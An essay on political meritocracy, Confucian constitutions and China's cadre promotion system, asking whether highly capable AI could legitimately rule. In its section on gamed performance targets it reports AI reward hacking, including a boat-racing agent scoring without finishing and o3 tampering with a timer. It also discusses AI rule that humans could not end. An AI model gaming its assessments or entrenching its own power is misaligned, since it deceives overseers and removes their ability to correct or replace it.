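# Political Meritocracy and Rule by Highly Capable AI

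## What political meritocracy is and how the argument reaches AI

A political meritocracy is a system of government designed to select leaders of superior ability and virtue. Voters may have a part in the selection or none. In modern democracies, by contrast, leaders hold office because citizens with equal votes chose them, whether or not they are the ablest people available. Thinkers in Greece and China defended meritocratic rule more than two thousand years ago, and over the past few decades a number of philosophers, many inspired by Confucius, have defended it again.

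Highly capable AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks, including those of government, would beat every human politician on at least some of the measures that meritocrats care about. If superior ability gives a person a claim to rule, does it also give an AI one? This is a question about legitimacy, the moral right to make and enforce binding decisions. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, more than 75% of Chinese respondents and 31% of British respondents favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. Opinion polls can't settle whether rule by AI would be legitimate, because the people who favour it could be wrong.

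### Rulers, voters and civil servants

The best-known living defender of political meritocracy is Daniel Bell, a political theorist who has taught in China for many years. In *Meritocracy Is a Good Thing*, he defines it as a system whose leaders have above-average ability and virtue and whose selection mechanism is designed to pick such leaders. A kingdom that happens to get a wise heir isn't a meritocracy, because it got a good ruler by luck. In *Political Meritocracy and Its Betrayal*, Mang explains that a meritocracy distributes the relevant political rights according to ability and virtue, whereas a democracy guarantees all citizens equal political standing.

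People often confuse political meritocracy with epistocracy, which distributes political power by knowledge or by the likelihood of deciding correctly. Epistocracy doesn't require virtue, and the power needn't be political office. A country that gave every graduate an extra vote would be a mild epistocracy, even if the graduates elected dishonest politicians.

Political meritocracy differs from hiring civil servants by merit. Britain has recruited officials through competitive examinations since the nineteenth century, but nobody calls it a political meritocracy because of that. Policy@Manchester (2015) quotes the governing doctrine from a memo by the senior official Robert Armstrong: the civil service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the duly elected government". Civil servants answer to ministers, who have the final say and alone answer to Parliament. Bell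 makes much the same distinction, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The China Model*, a review of his main book. Liberal democracies already select experts for narrow domains and expect them to be neutral, whereas Bell wants merit to decide who holds political power.

The same distinction applies to AI in government. An AI that drafts a budget for a minister who may reject it is in the official's position. AI rule begins when the system makes binding political decisions on its own judgment. Algocracy is a broader term for any government in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions, so a welfare office that has to follow a scoring formula would count. A handover is the deliberate transfer to AI of lasting control over government or over humanity's direction.

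Both meritocracy and epistocracy have long histories. Plato thought that democratic politicians must win over people who can't think well about hard political questions, so power goes to experts in manipulation. He wanted philosophers with the wisdom and character for the job to rule instead. In China, the idea of promoting the worthy and able spread as the old hereditary aristocracy fell apart. The Journal of Politics blog's *What’s wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule?* traces today's Confucian meritocracy to Confucius's version of this maxim. Chinese thinkers mostly accepted the maxim but disagreed about what it meant. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought talent was useful to a state only when virtue directed it. His younger contemporary Han Fei wanted officials with the skills for their particular tasks and thought morality in politics was dangerous. The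 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry describes a milder proposal, made by John Stuart Mill in 1861, to give every rational adult at least one vote and give more votes to people with more political expertise, which Mill measured by formal education.

### From knowing better to ruling

The most careful statement of the case for rule by the wise comes from an opponent of it, the Brown University philosopher David Estlund. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, takes the argument to rest on three tenets, which in plain words are these:

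1. The truth tenet: some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on the procedure that produced them.
2. The knowledge tenet: some people, relatively few, know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. The authority tenet: their knowledge gives them a title to rule, that is, a moral power to require things of other people by command.

The truth tenet is weaker than its name suggests. Estlund means only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Most people also accept in practice that some political outcomes are better than others, which Estlund shows with the example of a coin flip. If democracy mattered only because it is fair, flipping a coin to choose between two bills would be as good as voting, since everyone would have the same lack of influence over the result. Hardly anyone would accept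 that, because we expect people's views to be at least somewhat better than chance. Estlund uses the example as a step in defending democracy, while Bell, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, uses it against the claim that fairness is enough to justify one person, one vote.

The knowledge tenet is hard to deny too. It requires only that some people have better political judgment than others, and most people who have argued about politics believe that. A more promising reply is that a majority can judge better than an expert. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes sincerely, and votes independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.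 But real voters follow the same news and persuade one another, so their votes aren't independent, and critics doubt that actual elections ever meet Condorcet's conditions. Even if they did, the knowledge tenet could still be true, because some citizens can know more than others while the majority knows more than any of them.

The remaining tenet, authority, does not follow from the other two. The truth and knowledge tenets are about which decisions are good and who can recognise them, not about who may give orders to whom. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of Estlund's reply to epistocracy, states the missing link as a separate premise: if political questions have true answers, then the people who know the answers should rule. That premise needs an argument. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct,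 but what makes you boss?" It is easy to find cases where the premise looks false. For example, a doctor may know exactly what is wrong with you and how to fix it, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from your consent.

His example about religion is, to my mind's eye of any believer or atheist, harder to shrug off.

Suppose one religion is true. If knowledge entails authority, its believers ought to rule everyone else, including people who doubt it through an honest mistake. Estlund concludes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and he thinks claims to superior wisdom never are. *Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. Obeying an expert helps you only if it is easier than working out the answer yourself. In a society with deep disagreements, citizens have reason to follow different experts or none, so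 no single expert has authority over all of them.

A meritocrat can still try to repair the argument by weakening the authority tenet. In an earlier paper, *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund gave a version on which political knowledge is a strong moral reason for holding power, but one that other moral considerations may outweigh. This version is much harder to reject, because if someone knows what a country ought to do, that is surely some reason to give them power. How strong a reason it is depends on what justifies a government.

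Instrumentalism is the view that a form of government can be justified only by the quality of its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that one person's power over another must be justified in terms of the interests or rights of the person subject to it, so a distribution of political power can be justified only by its outcomes. For an instrumentalist, the authority tenet would follow from the other two with one added premise, that the people who know better would also govern better. Non-instrumentalism is the view that democracy has value apart from its results. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people with superior power to use force on others thereby have superior social status, so a society of equals needs an equal distribution of political power. Kolodny could grant that experts exist and would govern well, and still object to putting them in charge.

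### Five things to ask of a ruler

Meritocrats also owe an account of what merit consists of. Bell's has three parts, intellectual ability, social skill and virtue, and China Daily's *Merit matters* (2015) reports that he ranks them in that order. Two further demands concern institutions, since a theory of good rulers is of little use without a way to find them and a way to restrain them. Together they make a checklist that applies to humans and AI systems alike:

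1. Intellectual ability. The ruler can understand complicated policy questions and make sound, morally informed judgments about them.
2. Social skill. The ruler can persuade, negotiate and work with other people. Lechterman's description of an elected politician's week gives an idea of how much this covers: striking compromises with other legislators, managing staff, sitting on committees, hearing out people with a stake in some problem.
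3. Virtue. The ruler is committed to the good of the community. Bell (2017) sets the minimum at not misusing public resources for private interests, and admits that China's system has done badly at promoting officials who meet it.
4. Reliable selection. Some procedure can tell candidates who have these qualities from candidates who merely seem to. Tiwald and Reid, in *Meritocracy and the Tests of Virtue in Greek and Confucian Political Thought*, think this is a serious problem for virtue in particular, because character is hard to assess even in ordinary life and harder still for institutions working at the scale of a state.
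5. Safeguards once the ruler holds power. These include accountability, a ruler's duty to answer to others who can judge its conduct and sanction or remove it.

The list includes safeguards because meritocrats themselves see the need for them. Bell (2018), in *Introduction to The China Model*, says that rulers chosen for superior ability are likely to abuse their power, and suggests independent supervisory bodies, higher salaries and better moral education. Mang doubts that anything less than a strong commitment to democracy will be enough, since authoritarian rulers can use the language of merit to excuse repression.

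The scores on this list shouldn't simply be added up, because the effect of intellectual ability depends on a ruler's other qualities. Ability makes a good ruler better, but Bell, even though he puts virtue last, points out that immoral rulers with excellent analytical skills can do more damage than incompetent ones, who may not be able to work out how to get what they want. Whether an AI far more capable than us would rule well therefore depends almost entirely on the other four points.

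### The step to AI

The case for rule by the wise does not depend on the wise being human. If merit gives a claim to rule, and an AI has the most merit, then the AI has the strongest claim. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. Because the definition covers humans deciding collectively, it rules out the objection that a crowd would decide better than the expert.

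Lechterman imagines a ruler of this kind, an "algocrat" that reads everything humanity has digitised and then governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. He thinks instrumentalists can defend democracy for now by pointing to bias, hacking and manipulation in current AI systems. But if engineers overcame those problems, he thinks, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to delegate political decisions to the algocrat. That seems right, because someone who supports democracy only for its results has no reason to keep it when something else gets better ones.

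A large gap in competence may also be a problem for non-instrumentalists. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) compares the right to an equal say with the right to run one's own life. Your right to run your own life doesn't depend on your being good at it, yet parents may overrule small children, whose competence is so low that interference prevents serious mistakes. Perhaps a large enough gap in competence could override the right to an equal say too. Estlund believes democrats may have an answer to this, but he insists that they need one. He adds that a gap is probably not enough, and that the person whose choices are at stake must also fall below some threshold of competence. I may not take over a capable adult's decisions just because I would make better ones. So an AI could be far better at governing than human voters and still lack a justification for overruling them, unless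 the voters also govern badly by some absolute standard.

A meritocrat might propose a similar threshold for merit. Bell's definition requires above-average leaders, and perhaps merit works like a driving licence, which gives everyone who passes the test an equal claim to the road. The AI would then be eligible for office without having the best claim to it. But the usual reason for wanting able leaders is that they govern better, and that is still a reason to prefer the more able of two candidates who both pass the threshold. Even if the AI were merely eligible, it could still end up in power.

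So a meritocrat has to accept the conclusion, deny that the AI has merit, or add a requirement for ruling that merit alone does not meet. It is most plausible to deny that the AI has virtue. An AI may be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals and values it is meant to have, but one can reasonably ask whether this is virtue or only looks like it from the outside. It is riskier to deny that an AI could have the intellectual ability, since better systems could prove this wrong at any time.

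Bell doesn't accept AI rule. In an interview with the Center on National Security (2020), he said that machines are there to serve us and worried that advanced AI could reverse the relationship. He and his co-author Wang Pei argue that machines should be subordinate because they lack consciousness and feelings, which are distinct from intellect, social skill and commitment to the public. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes another condition, that legitimacy requires an authorization that people can withhold, within a community of relative equals. On this view, deference to a superintelligent agent would make the authorization unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist the agent's judgment.

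Bell already accepts something like this for human rulers. He thinks a meritocracy can solve its legitimacy problem only with more political participation, including some form of explicit consent by the people. But a condition strict enough to exclude the AI may also exclude the human rulers meritocrats favour. If an AI may not rule because the public never consented to it, a committee of carefully examined officials may not rule without public consent either. A meritocrat could avoid this by requiring rulers to be human, but would then have to explain why a theory of merit should give so much weight to a quality that competent and incompetent politicians share.

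## China's cadre system: promotion by performance

Bell's main example of a political meritocracy is an improved version of modern China. In *The China Model* (2015), he defends a "vertical" system, with democracy at the lowest levels of government, meritocracy at the top, and experiments with both in between. In *Vertical Democratic Meritocracy in China* (2018), he explains why the levels should differ. Villagers understand local needs and can judge the candidates, and if they choose badly, the damage is small. National leaders face complicated problems that affect other countries and future generations, and a bad enough mistake by a great power's leaders could be catastrophic for everyone.

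Bell would welcome public consultation and more free speech at the top, and some moral education in the villages. But he rules out competitive elections for national leaders, because voters could pick someone with no experience, and because elected leaders spend their time raising money and thinking about the next vote. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also argues that people won't go through the long training for high office without a guarantee that it will be worthwhile, which requires one party to stay in power. The reviewer answers that trainees only need worthwhile work to do while their party is out of office.

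An AI gives up no other career by training for government, so a country could keep a trained AI in reserve and let voters decide every few years whether to use it. If the most capable candidate for office were an AI, Bell would lose one of his main arguments for one-party rule.

Bell says that China falls far short of his ideal. Even the democratic bottom layer is weak. Bell (2017) reports in *Assessing China's Political System* that vote-buying in villages is so common that the government's anti-corruption campaign mostly ignores it, and that the party sometimes appoints a secretary from above to counterbalance an elected village head. Yao (2026) warns in *Walking a Tightrope* that when Bell moves between ideal and reality, some readers suspect him of defending current practice in the name of meritocracy. People can easily make the mistake of mixing ideal and reality when they discuss AI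 too, by comparing a perfectly aligned system with actual politicians.

### How an official rises

Party officials, called cadres, usually start by passing a competitive examination and taking a junior post. Their superiors set targets for things like economic growth, tax revenue and public order, and review the results. The party moves promising cadres between regions and between party and government jobs. They typically spend a long period in a poor rural area, which Bell hopes will make them more sensitive to the needs of the worst-off.

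The party's Organization Department runs the selection for senior posts. Li Yuanchao, then its minister, described to Bell how the department had chosen its own secretary general. Candidates went through nominations, written and oral examinations, and inspections of their performance and virtue. A committee of twelve ministers then decided, and the winner needed the support of at least eight. Outsiders can't check how well this works. When Bell asked a department leader in Shanxi province why the process wasn't more open, the leader compared it to academic hiring, where committees also deliberate in private. He added that the department picks its own people partly for their ability to keep secrets.

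In their 2024 book *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, Su and Tao dispute many economists' description of the lower levels of government as a tournament, in which local leaders compete to produce growth and the winners are promoted. Work achievement is only one of five areas in a cadre's assessment, and growth is only part of it. The final rating depends on the opinions of peers, subordinates and superiors, and no formal rule links a good rating to a promotion. Each tier of government assesses the tier below, so practice varies from place to place. The system began to work in practice only in the later 1990s, too late to explain the rapid growth of earlier years. Su and Tao believe its real purpose is to make local officials carry out their basic duties.

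### Whether growth earns promotion

The tournament theory owes much to *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005), in which Li and Zhou found that, between 1979 and 1995, top provincial leaders with better economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. But Su and Tao report that in 2010, Tao and other colleagues corrected errors in the data and couldn't reproduce the result.

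*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) uses a statistical method to estimate, from partial information, the rank of each member of the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior party members. It finds no evidence that economic growth earned anyone a higher rank at any party congress of the reform era. Ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue all helped. Revenue is useful to the central government immediately, whereas the benefits of growth mostly go to other people.

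Connections and performance may also work together. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim examined provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009, in a 2015 study that Su and Tao cite as support for both views. They counted a leader as connected if he had worked in the same branch of party or government, at the same time, as someone now on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. A one-standard-deviation rise in growth increased the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones, a large difference given that the average chance was only 7%. Weak performers rarely rose even with connections. One explanation is that top leaders want able colleagues but fear being overthrown by them, so they promote able people they trust.

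Su and Tao's own study, which covers provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020, casts the most doubt on promotion by merit. A talented official may both produce growth and attract powerful friends, which is a problem for the earlier work. To try to solve it, Su and Tao compared each official with himself over time, as changes at the top brought his patrons into power or removed them. Growth didn't improve officials' chances of promotion under any of the period's four core leaders. Having worked closely with the core leader did, while sharing his birthplace or college gave no such lasting advantage.

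The evidence for promotion by performance is better at lower levels of government. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, compared provincial, city and county leaders appointed between 1999 and 2007 and found that economic performance mattered more for promotion at the lower levels. Results for cities alone are mixed. Landry, in *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, found that a city's economy had little effect on its mayor's promotion between 1990 and 2000. Shi, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied city party secretaries between 2002 and 2013 and found that higher GDP per head was associated with better chances of promotion, and that average growth over a secretary's tenure had a much larger effect. The two results are compatible if performance assessment only became serious in the late 1990s, though the studies also cover different posts.

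This is awkward for Bell's vertical model, because he wants merit to count most at the top and elections near the bottom, yet performance seems to count most near the bottom. Bell replies that political scientists define merit too narrowly, as economic growth. He argues that social skill matters more in higher posts and that an official with many allies gets more done, so patronage at the top may even be a sign that the meritocracy is working well.

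This reply makes the theory hard to disprove, because it counts promotion for connections, as well as promotion for growth, as evidence of merit. Su and Tao's method also raises a problem for the reply. An official keeps his social skills when his patron retires, so if those skills explained his rise, his prospects shouldn't depend much on who is in power. Bell has since shifted his emphasis. In *Author's Response*, Bell (2026) says that the system is especially good at choosing mid-level officials, because ability and performance matter more at that level than loyalty to official ideology. This claim fits the evidence better, but it concedes much of the case for meritocracy at the top.

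Su and Tao think competence and loyalty conflict, because several patrons compete for an able official, who then depends on none of them. An AI in one of these posts could be extremely able and still completely loyal to whoever controls it. Rulers would no longer have to choose between the two, and administration might improve a great deal. However, rulers would also lose a constraint, since they currently depend on officials who may delay or refuse orders.

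Bell saw a mild case of this as a dean at Shandong University. In early 2022 he and his colleagues had to enforce pandemic lockdowns that were clearly going to fail, and he now wants mid-level officials to have more discretion. An AI dean would have enforced the lockdowns more thoroughly than any human unless it had discretion too, in which case it would have been deciding for itself which orders to follow rather than simply carrying out other people's policies.

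### When the figures become the goal

Officials can also improve their numbers without governing any better, for example by neglecting work that the numbers don't measure. GDP includes road construction but not social-security transfers, and the review *Meritocracy with Chinese characteristics* uses this to explain why China's welfare system is so far behind its infrastructure.

The other way is to make the numbers up. Local officials have long supplied the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and the superiors have little reason to look closely, because their own results depend on the same totals. In January 2017 the governor of the northeastern province of Liaoning admitted that officials there had faked fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. A year later the government of Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 didn't exist. For years the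 provinces' reported GDPs added up to more than the national GDP. Su and Tao conclude that such manipulation makes the assessment results practically unusable.

Promotion studies that rely on official figures are also harder to interpret, because where growth seems to earn promotion, some of the reward may be going to officials who are good at exaggerating. In response, Beijing stopped letting the provinces calculate their own GDP. The national statistics bureau has done it instead, starting with the figures for 2019.

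An AI governor would have no career to advance, so it would lack the usual motive for inflating GDP. But measured targets shape an AI more deeply than they shape an official. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score the system's behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the system can get a high score without doing what its developers wanted, training may reinforce that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking.

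Both of the officials' tricks have close counterparts in AI. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI learned to circle, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race, but it still outscored human players on average. This is similar to officials building roads because roads count toward promotion. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model tampered with the timer instead, which is much closer to what happened in Liaoning.

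In some ways the problem is easier to manage with an AI. Engineers can put copies of an AI in charge of thousands of simulated counties, whereas nobody can rerun an official's career under different conditions. They can then check whether things nobody told the AI to pursue, such as the welfare of the poor, improve along with the official targets. They can also keep the AI away from the statistics office, although this gets harder as governments use AI to collect and check their data.

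In other ways it is harder. An official who inflates growth usually knows the truth, and his reason to lie disappears once he is too old for promotion. An AI that learned in training to please its assessors may keep doing so in office, even when it has nothing to gain. Rivals have a motive to expose a dishonest county secretary, but if one AI ran every county, all of them might go wrong in the same way, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. A highly capable AI could also cheat to meet a target in ways its overseers wouldn't recognise.

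So putting AI in these posts would probably move the problem from the yearly assessment to the training, and make what remained of it harder to detect. Better targets would help, and China has already tried adding environmental protection to its assessments. Bell wants more attention to popular opinion and more evaluation by peers, who notice things that don't show up in statistics. But an AI's closest peers would be other AI systems, which may have learned the same tricks from similar training. The difficulty is also greatest at the top, because people disagree about what would count as a measure of governing a whole country well, while a county has at least some rough measures of success.

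### Corruption, a closed elite and legitimacy

Bell concedes three general problems with political meritocracy: rulers may abuse their power, the elite may become a closed class, and people outside it may not accept its right to rule. In *The Future of Meritocracy* (2018), Zhang Yongle traces this list to Michael Young's satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), which gave the word a bad name among Western political scientists for decades.

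Bell's book relied partly on collective leadership and on term and age limits to prevent abuse of power. In March 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on after 2023. Sheng and Xiao (2018) defended the change, arguing that a political system should be judged by whether it can decide quickly under uncertainty while maintaining accountability. In a footnote, Bell called recent developments "not encouraging" and pointed out that elected leaders in countries such as Turkey and Hungary abuse their power too. That is true, but China's term limit still failed as a safeguard, because it was removed before it could require Xi to step down.

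Yao argues that meritocracy has no effective way to stop a charismatic leader from becoming a tyrant, and that such a leader will always reward loyalty as the first "merit". Bell replies that China still has collective leadership in principle, but admits that outsiders don't know whether Xi's colleagues ever challenge him.

The party has given more attention to ordinary corruption. Chenyang Li's *China's Anti-corruption Calls for Reform* (2026) cites official figures of 4,648,000 investigations between 2012 and 2022. One banker, Lai Xiaomin, admitted taking 1.79 billion yuan in bribes, and the state executed him in 2021. Bell thinks the anti-corruption campaign has worked, and that the party should now move from fear to moral education based on the Confucian classics. Li answers that most of the corrupt officials in Chinese history had surely read the classics. He also doubts that a party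 can police itself without a free press, since investigators were still finding new cases after a decade. Bell now sees a serious drawback to the campaign too, which is that punishing so many officials made the leaders many enemies, and this has made the leaders more paranoid and repressive.

An AI in Lai's post would have had no use for the money. That would remove the most familiar motive for corruption, though the people who operate the AI would still have it. The risk of abuse of power is worse with an AI, because it would not grow old and die. Death has limited every dictator's rule so far, even when the dictator abolished term limits. An AI's rule would end only if someone else kept both the authority and the practical ability to replace it.

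The worry about a closed elite is partly that children of rich families have a better chance of reaching high office. Bell's main remedy is to reduce economic inequality, together with quotas for disadvantaged groups and more varied standards of merit. Another worry is that a closed elite will have a narrow outlook. Bell learns from Daoist critics of meritocracy that even the wisest person sees only part of the truth, and concludes that governments need officials with different backgrounds and talents. The National Interest's *Beijing Bull* goes further, arguing that unelected leaders may be more prone to error than voters because they are not corrected by public criticism.

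AI systems in high office would not owe their positions to rich parents, but no human, rich or poor, could then hold those offices. Copies of one system would also be much less varied than a committee of people from different provinces. Bell has become more pessimistic about China's present leadership, but he expects improvement when a more open-minded generation takes over, because almost every Chinese person under 50 he has met favours a more open government. AI systems, by contrast, would be replaced by a new generation only when somebody decided to train one, and whoever decided could choose to keep the old values.

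Bell concedes most to democrats on legitimacy. He thinks the party's current sources of support (nationalism, good performance and belief in meritocracy) won't be enough in future. He has proposed a referendum in which citizens could approve the system for a long period, such as fifty years. After the Brexit vote made him less confident in referendums, he suggested that voters might first have to pass a simple multiple-choice test written by independent experts. This weakens the proposal, because the referendum was meant to win over people the system excludes, and a test would exclude some of them again.

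Zhang Yongle looks to the revolutionary period for another remedy. At that time, a model worker could enter politics, and the party told its officials to go out among ordinary people and learn from them. People may accept a hierarchy more readily if they can imagine rising in it. An AI government could listen to citizens on a scale no party could manage, but it couldn't offer them the hope of rising within it.

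Zhang Qianfan, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the choice between meritocracy and democracy. In *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* (Bell and Zhang, 2025), he argues that electoral democracy is a form of meritocracy because it is the best way to get good government and prevent abuses of power. Bell grants that elections originally added a check for merit to the older practice of choosing officials by lot, but he accuses Zhang of comparing the worst of Chinese reality with the best that elections could achieve.

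One question between them is whether the right to define merit belongs to the virtuous few in government or to the many people they are supposed to serve. If it belongs to the many, an AI that outscores every cadre on every assessment has only met the standards of the people who wrote the assessments. The public could adopt those standards in a referendum like Bell's. But a fifty-year mandate for an AI government would have to cover systems that don't exist yet, so voters would know very little about what they were approving.

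## Confucian constitutions and the requirement of virtue

Two Chinese philosophers have designed Confucian constitutions that, unlike Bell's vertical model, include an elected house in the national legislature. Tongdong Bai of Fudan University would add a second house chosen for merit. Jiang Qing, who founded a private Confucian academy in Guizhou, would add two more houses and give one of them a veto. Both want the unelected members to have virtue as well as ability, and virtue is the part of merit that an AI seems least likely to have.

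### Bai's two houses

In *Against Political Equality*, Bai (2020) says he wants to save liberalism by limiting democracy. He keeps individual rights and the rule of law, and objects only to one person, one vote. According to Tan's (2021) review of the book, Bai finds four faults in this voting system. First, voters know too little about politics and often don't care. Second, they are suspicious of elites, including competent ones. Third, they neglect people who have no vote, such as foreigners and future generations. Fourth, they neglect minorities and the powerless. Bai blames individualism for the last three. He thinks the first is incurable because modern states are so large that most citizens can't be well informed about political matters, however hard they and their governments try.

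Bai's remedy is democracy at the local level and a mixed legislature at higher levels. Voters elect the lower house. Members of the upper house qualify by examination, recommendation or experience, and in an earlier version that Mang describes, they must also accept the basic ideas of Confucianism. Bai bases this division of labour on Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, whom he reads as holding that ordinary people can tell whether they are satisfied with their government but not which policies will satisfy them. The lower house therefore expresses how people feel, and the upper house judges which policies to adopt, including on behalf of people without votes.

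Bai wants the houses to check each other, but he intends the theory to fit a range of institutions, and a lot depends on which one a country picks. If each house can block the other's bills, the upper house could stop a tax cut that future generations would have to pay for, but it couldn't pass a carbon tax that the elected house opposes. Climate policy is one of Bai's main examples of democratic failure, and that is mostly a failure to act, which a second veto would not fix. In *Democracy or Hierarchy?*, the Princeton theorist Patten points out that the United States, Bai's usual example, already has powerful institutions that thwart majorities, including the Senate and the Supreme Court, and that they may be partly responsible for its record on climate.

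Tan reads the elected house as much weaker than this, as a feedback channel that the meritocrats may take into account or ignore. If she is right, the upper house could pass the carbon tax, but it could also pass anything else. Bai would then have to rely more on his other safeguards: moral education, the rule of law, and an upper house with too many members to form a single interest group. Tan doubts that these would restrain an elite, given what sociologists have found about elites elsewhere. A large membership would also fail as a safeguard if the members were copies of one AI system.

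### Jiang's three houses

Jiang was a Marxist student activist before he turned to Confucianism in the 1980s. In *Introduction*, which opens Jiang's book on a Confucian constitution, Bell explains that Jiang objects to democracy because it recognises only one source of legitimacy. Jiang thinks popular sovereignty is the medieval sovereignty of God with the people in God's place. He argues that a majority may want something immoral, such as racism or imperial conquest, and that democracy favours voters' short-term interests when they conflict with the interests of humanity. He worries most about the environment, which he thinks no Green party can protect unless democracy itself changes radically.

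He argues that political power needs three kinds of legitimacy, and he gives each its own house:

1. The House of Ru, or Confucian scholars, represents the legitimacy of heaven, a sacred morality that stands above anyone's wishes. Scholars nominate the candidates, who take examinations on the Confucian classics and serve a trial period in lower levels of government. Jiang wants this house to correct immoral majorities and protect nature and future generations.
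2. The House of the Nation represents the legitimacy of earth, meaning history and culture. A direct descendant of Confucius leads it and picks the other members from groups such as the descendants of sages and rulers, history professors, retired judges and diplomats, and representatives of the main religions. It guards against a people discarding its own traditions for an imported ideology, which Jiang believes has happened to China repeatedly since the early twentieth century.
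3. The House of the People represents the popular will. Its members come from elections, partly by universal suffrage and partly through occupational constituencies.

A bill needs the support of two of the three houses. Only the House of Ru, the scholars' house, can veto a bill by itself, and Mang notes that this veto is permanent. If the scholars and the House of the Nation agree, a law can pass even if every elected member opposes it.

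Political scientists measure voting power with the Shapley–Shubik index. The three houses can declare their support for a bill one after another in six possible orders, and a house's power is the share of those orders in which its support turns the bill into law. The House of Ru does this in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so its scholars hold two-thirds of the voting power.

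Jiang replies that the other two houses restrain the scholars. For example, they could defeat a House of Ru bill to restrict religious freedom, whereas Iran's Guardian Council faces no such restraint from the Iranian parliament. The other houses do limit what the scholars can enact, but the scholars would still control what the other houses can enact. The voting rule also fits badly with Jiang's theory that power needs all three kinds of legitimacy, since a law can pass without the popular kind. He could say that the three kinds justify the constitution as a whole and not each statute. Even so, a house that the other two can outvote on everything does little to express the popular will.

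A separate Academy of scholars would watch over the whole government. Jiang took the idea from Huang Zongxi, a seventeenth-century Confucian who wanted scholars to question the emperor. The Academy would set the examinations, train members for the House of Ru, preside at state ceremonies, and record what the highest leaders say and do. It would also award these leaders posthumous titles, in the hope that concern for their reputation would improve their conduct. If an AI held office, the record could be complete, because computers can log everything. The titles would affect the AI's conduct only if it cared how people remembered it, and they might never be awarded, because an AI might not die.

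### What Confucians mean by virtue

The central Confucian virtue is humaneness. Mencius thought everyone is born with the seed of it, the compassion that makes anyone feel alarm on seeing a small child about to fall into a well. Tan criticises Bai for sometimes confusing compassion, a feeling people simply have, with humaneness, a virtue they have to cultivate. If people were born with humaneness, they would not need self-cultivation. A humane ruler cares for the people's material and moral welfare.

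Cultivating virtue starts in the family, where children learn to care about others. They gradually extend this care to neighbours, fellow citizens and foreigners, though Confucians don't expect anyone to care about strangers as much as about parents. *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu 2023) describes a Confucian ethics of roles, in which people become good by living as a child, a parent, a friend or an official and reflecting on what the role requires. Being a good son or daughter is the model for being a loyal minister. Ritual trains the feelings that go with each role. In the traditional system, an official whose parent died left office to mourn for three years, and the state accepted his absence.

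This makes virtue hard to examine. A written exam on the classics only tests whether candidates know what a humane person would do, which is presumably why Jiang adds the trial period. Any current AI model would do well on the written exam.

### Whether the designs would last

Baldwin Wong, writing on The Journal of Politics blog, argues that a Confucian meritocracy would be unstable even if it chose its elites fairly. People disagree deeply about what governments should do, so many would live under policies they reject, with little chance of changing them. He expects them to withdraw from politics until the government damages one of their basic interests, then riot, then withdraw again. Wong admits that democracies also alienate people, but losers in a democracy can wait for the next election.

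This is a stronger objection to Bell's model than to Bai's, which has national elections, free speech and a right to protest. But Patten predicts that people with liberal rights will use them to demand full democracy, so the regime must eventually either take the rights away or give in. Bell used to favour a two-house system and abandoned it for a similar reason. According to Bai's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bell argues in *The China Model* that once people feel empowered by the vote, the elected house will overshadow the other one. One of his examples is the British House of Lords, which since 1911 has been able to delay most bills but not block them.

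Bai can answer that liberal democracies have long had unelected bodies, and that the American Supreme Court, which Patten himself mentions, is still very powerful. But Bai's upper house would have to justify its authority by claiming that most citizens are unfit to judge, which the Court does not do. Tang (2022), in *Is Confucian Political Meritocracy a Viable Alternative to Democracy?*, thinks modern Chinese people would find this claim intolerable, because they have learned to regard one another as equals over a century of reform and revolution. The Communist Party helped teach them this, and Tang thinks it would be political suicide for the party to defend its rule openly in the name of inequality. He also makes the good historical point that even if the early United States was a hybrid regime of the Confucian type, as Bai claims, it didn't stay one.

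An upper house of highly capable AI systems might not lose power as the House of Lords did. Voters lost patience with hereditary peers who had no obvious claim to know better, but they would have less reason to lose patience with a house whose forecasts kept proving correct. The elected house would then risk being overshadowed.

### The classics and equal standing

Some critics object on Confucian grounds. Jin (2021), in *Classic Confucian Thought and Political Meritocracy*, argues that the division of labour between the able few and everybody else doesn't fit what the classics say about voluntariness and political authority. Mencius, for example, thought people would turn to a humane ruler as naturally as water flows downhill, and no examination can show that a candidate would have this effect.

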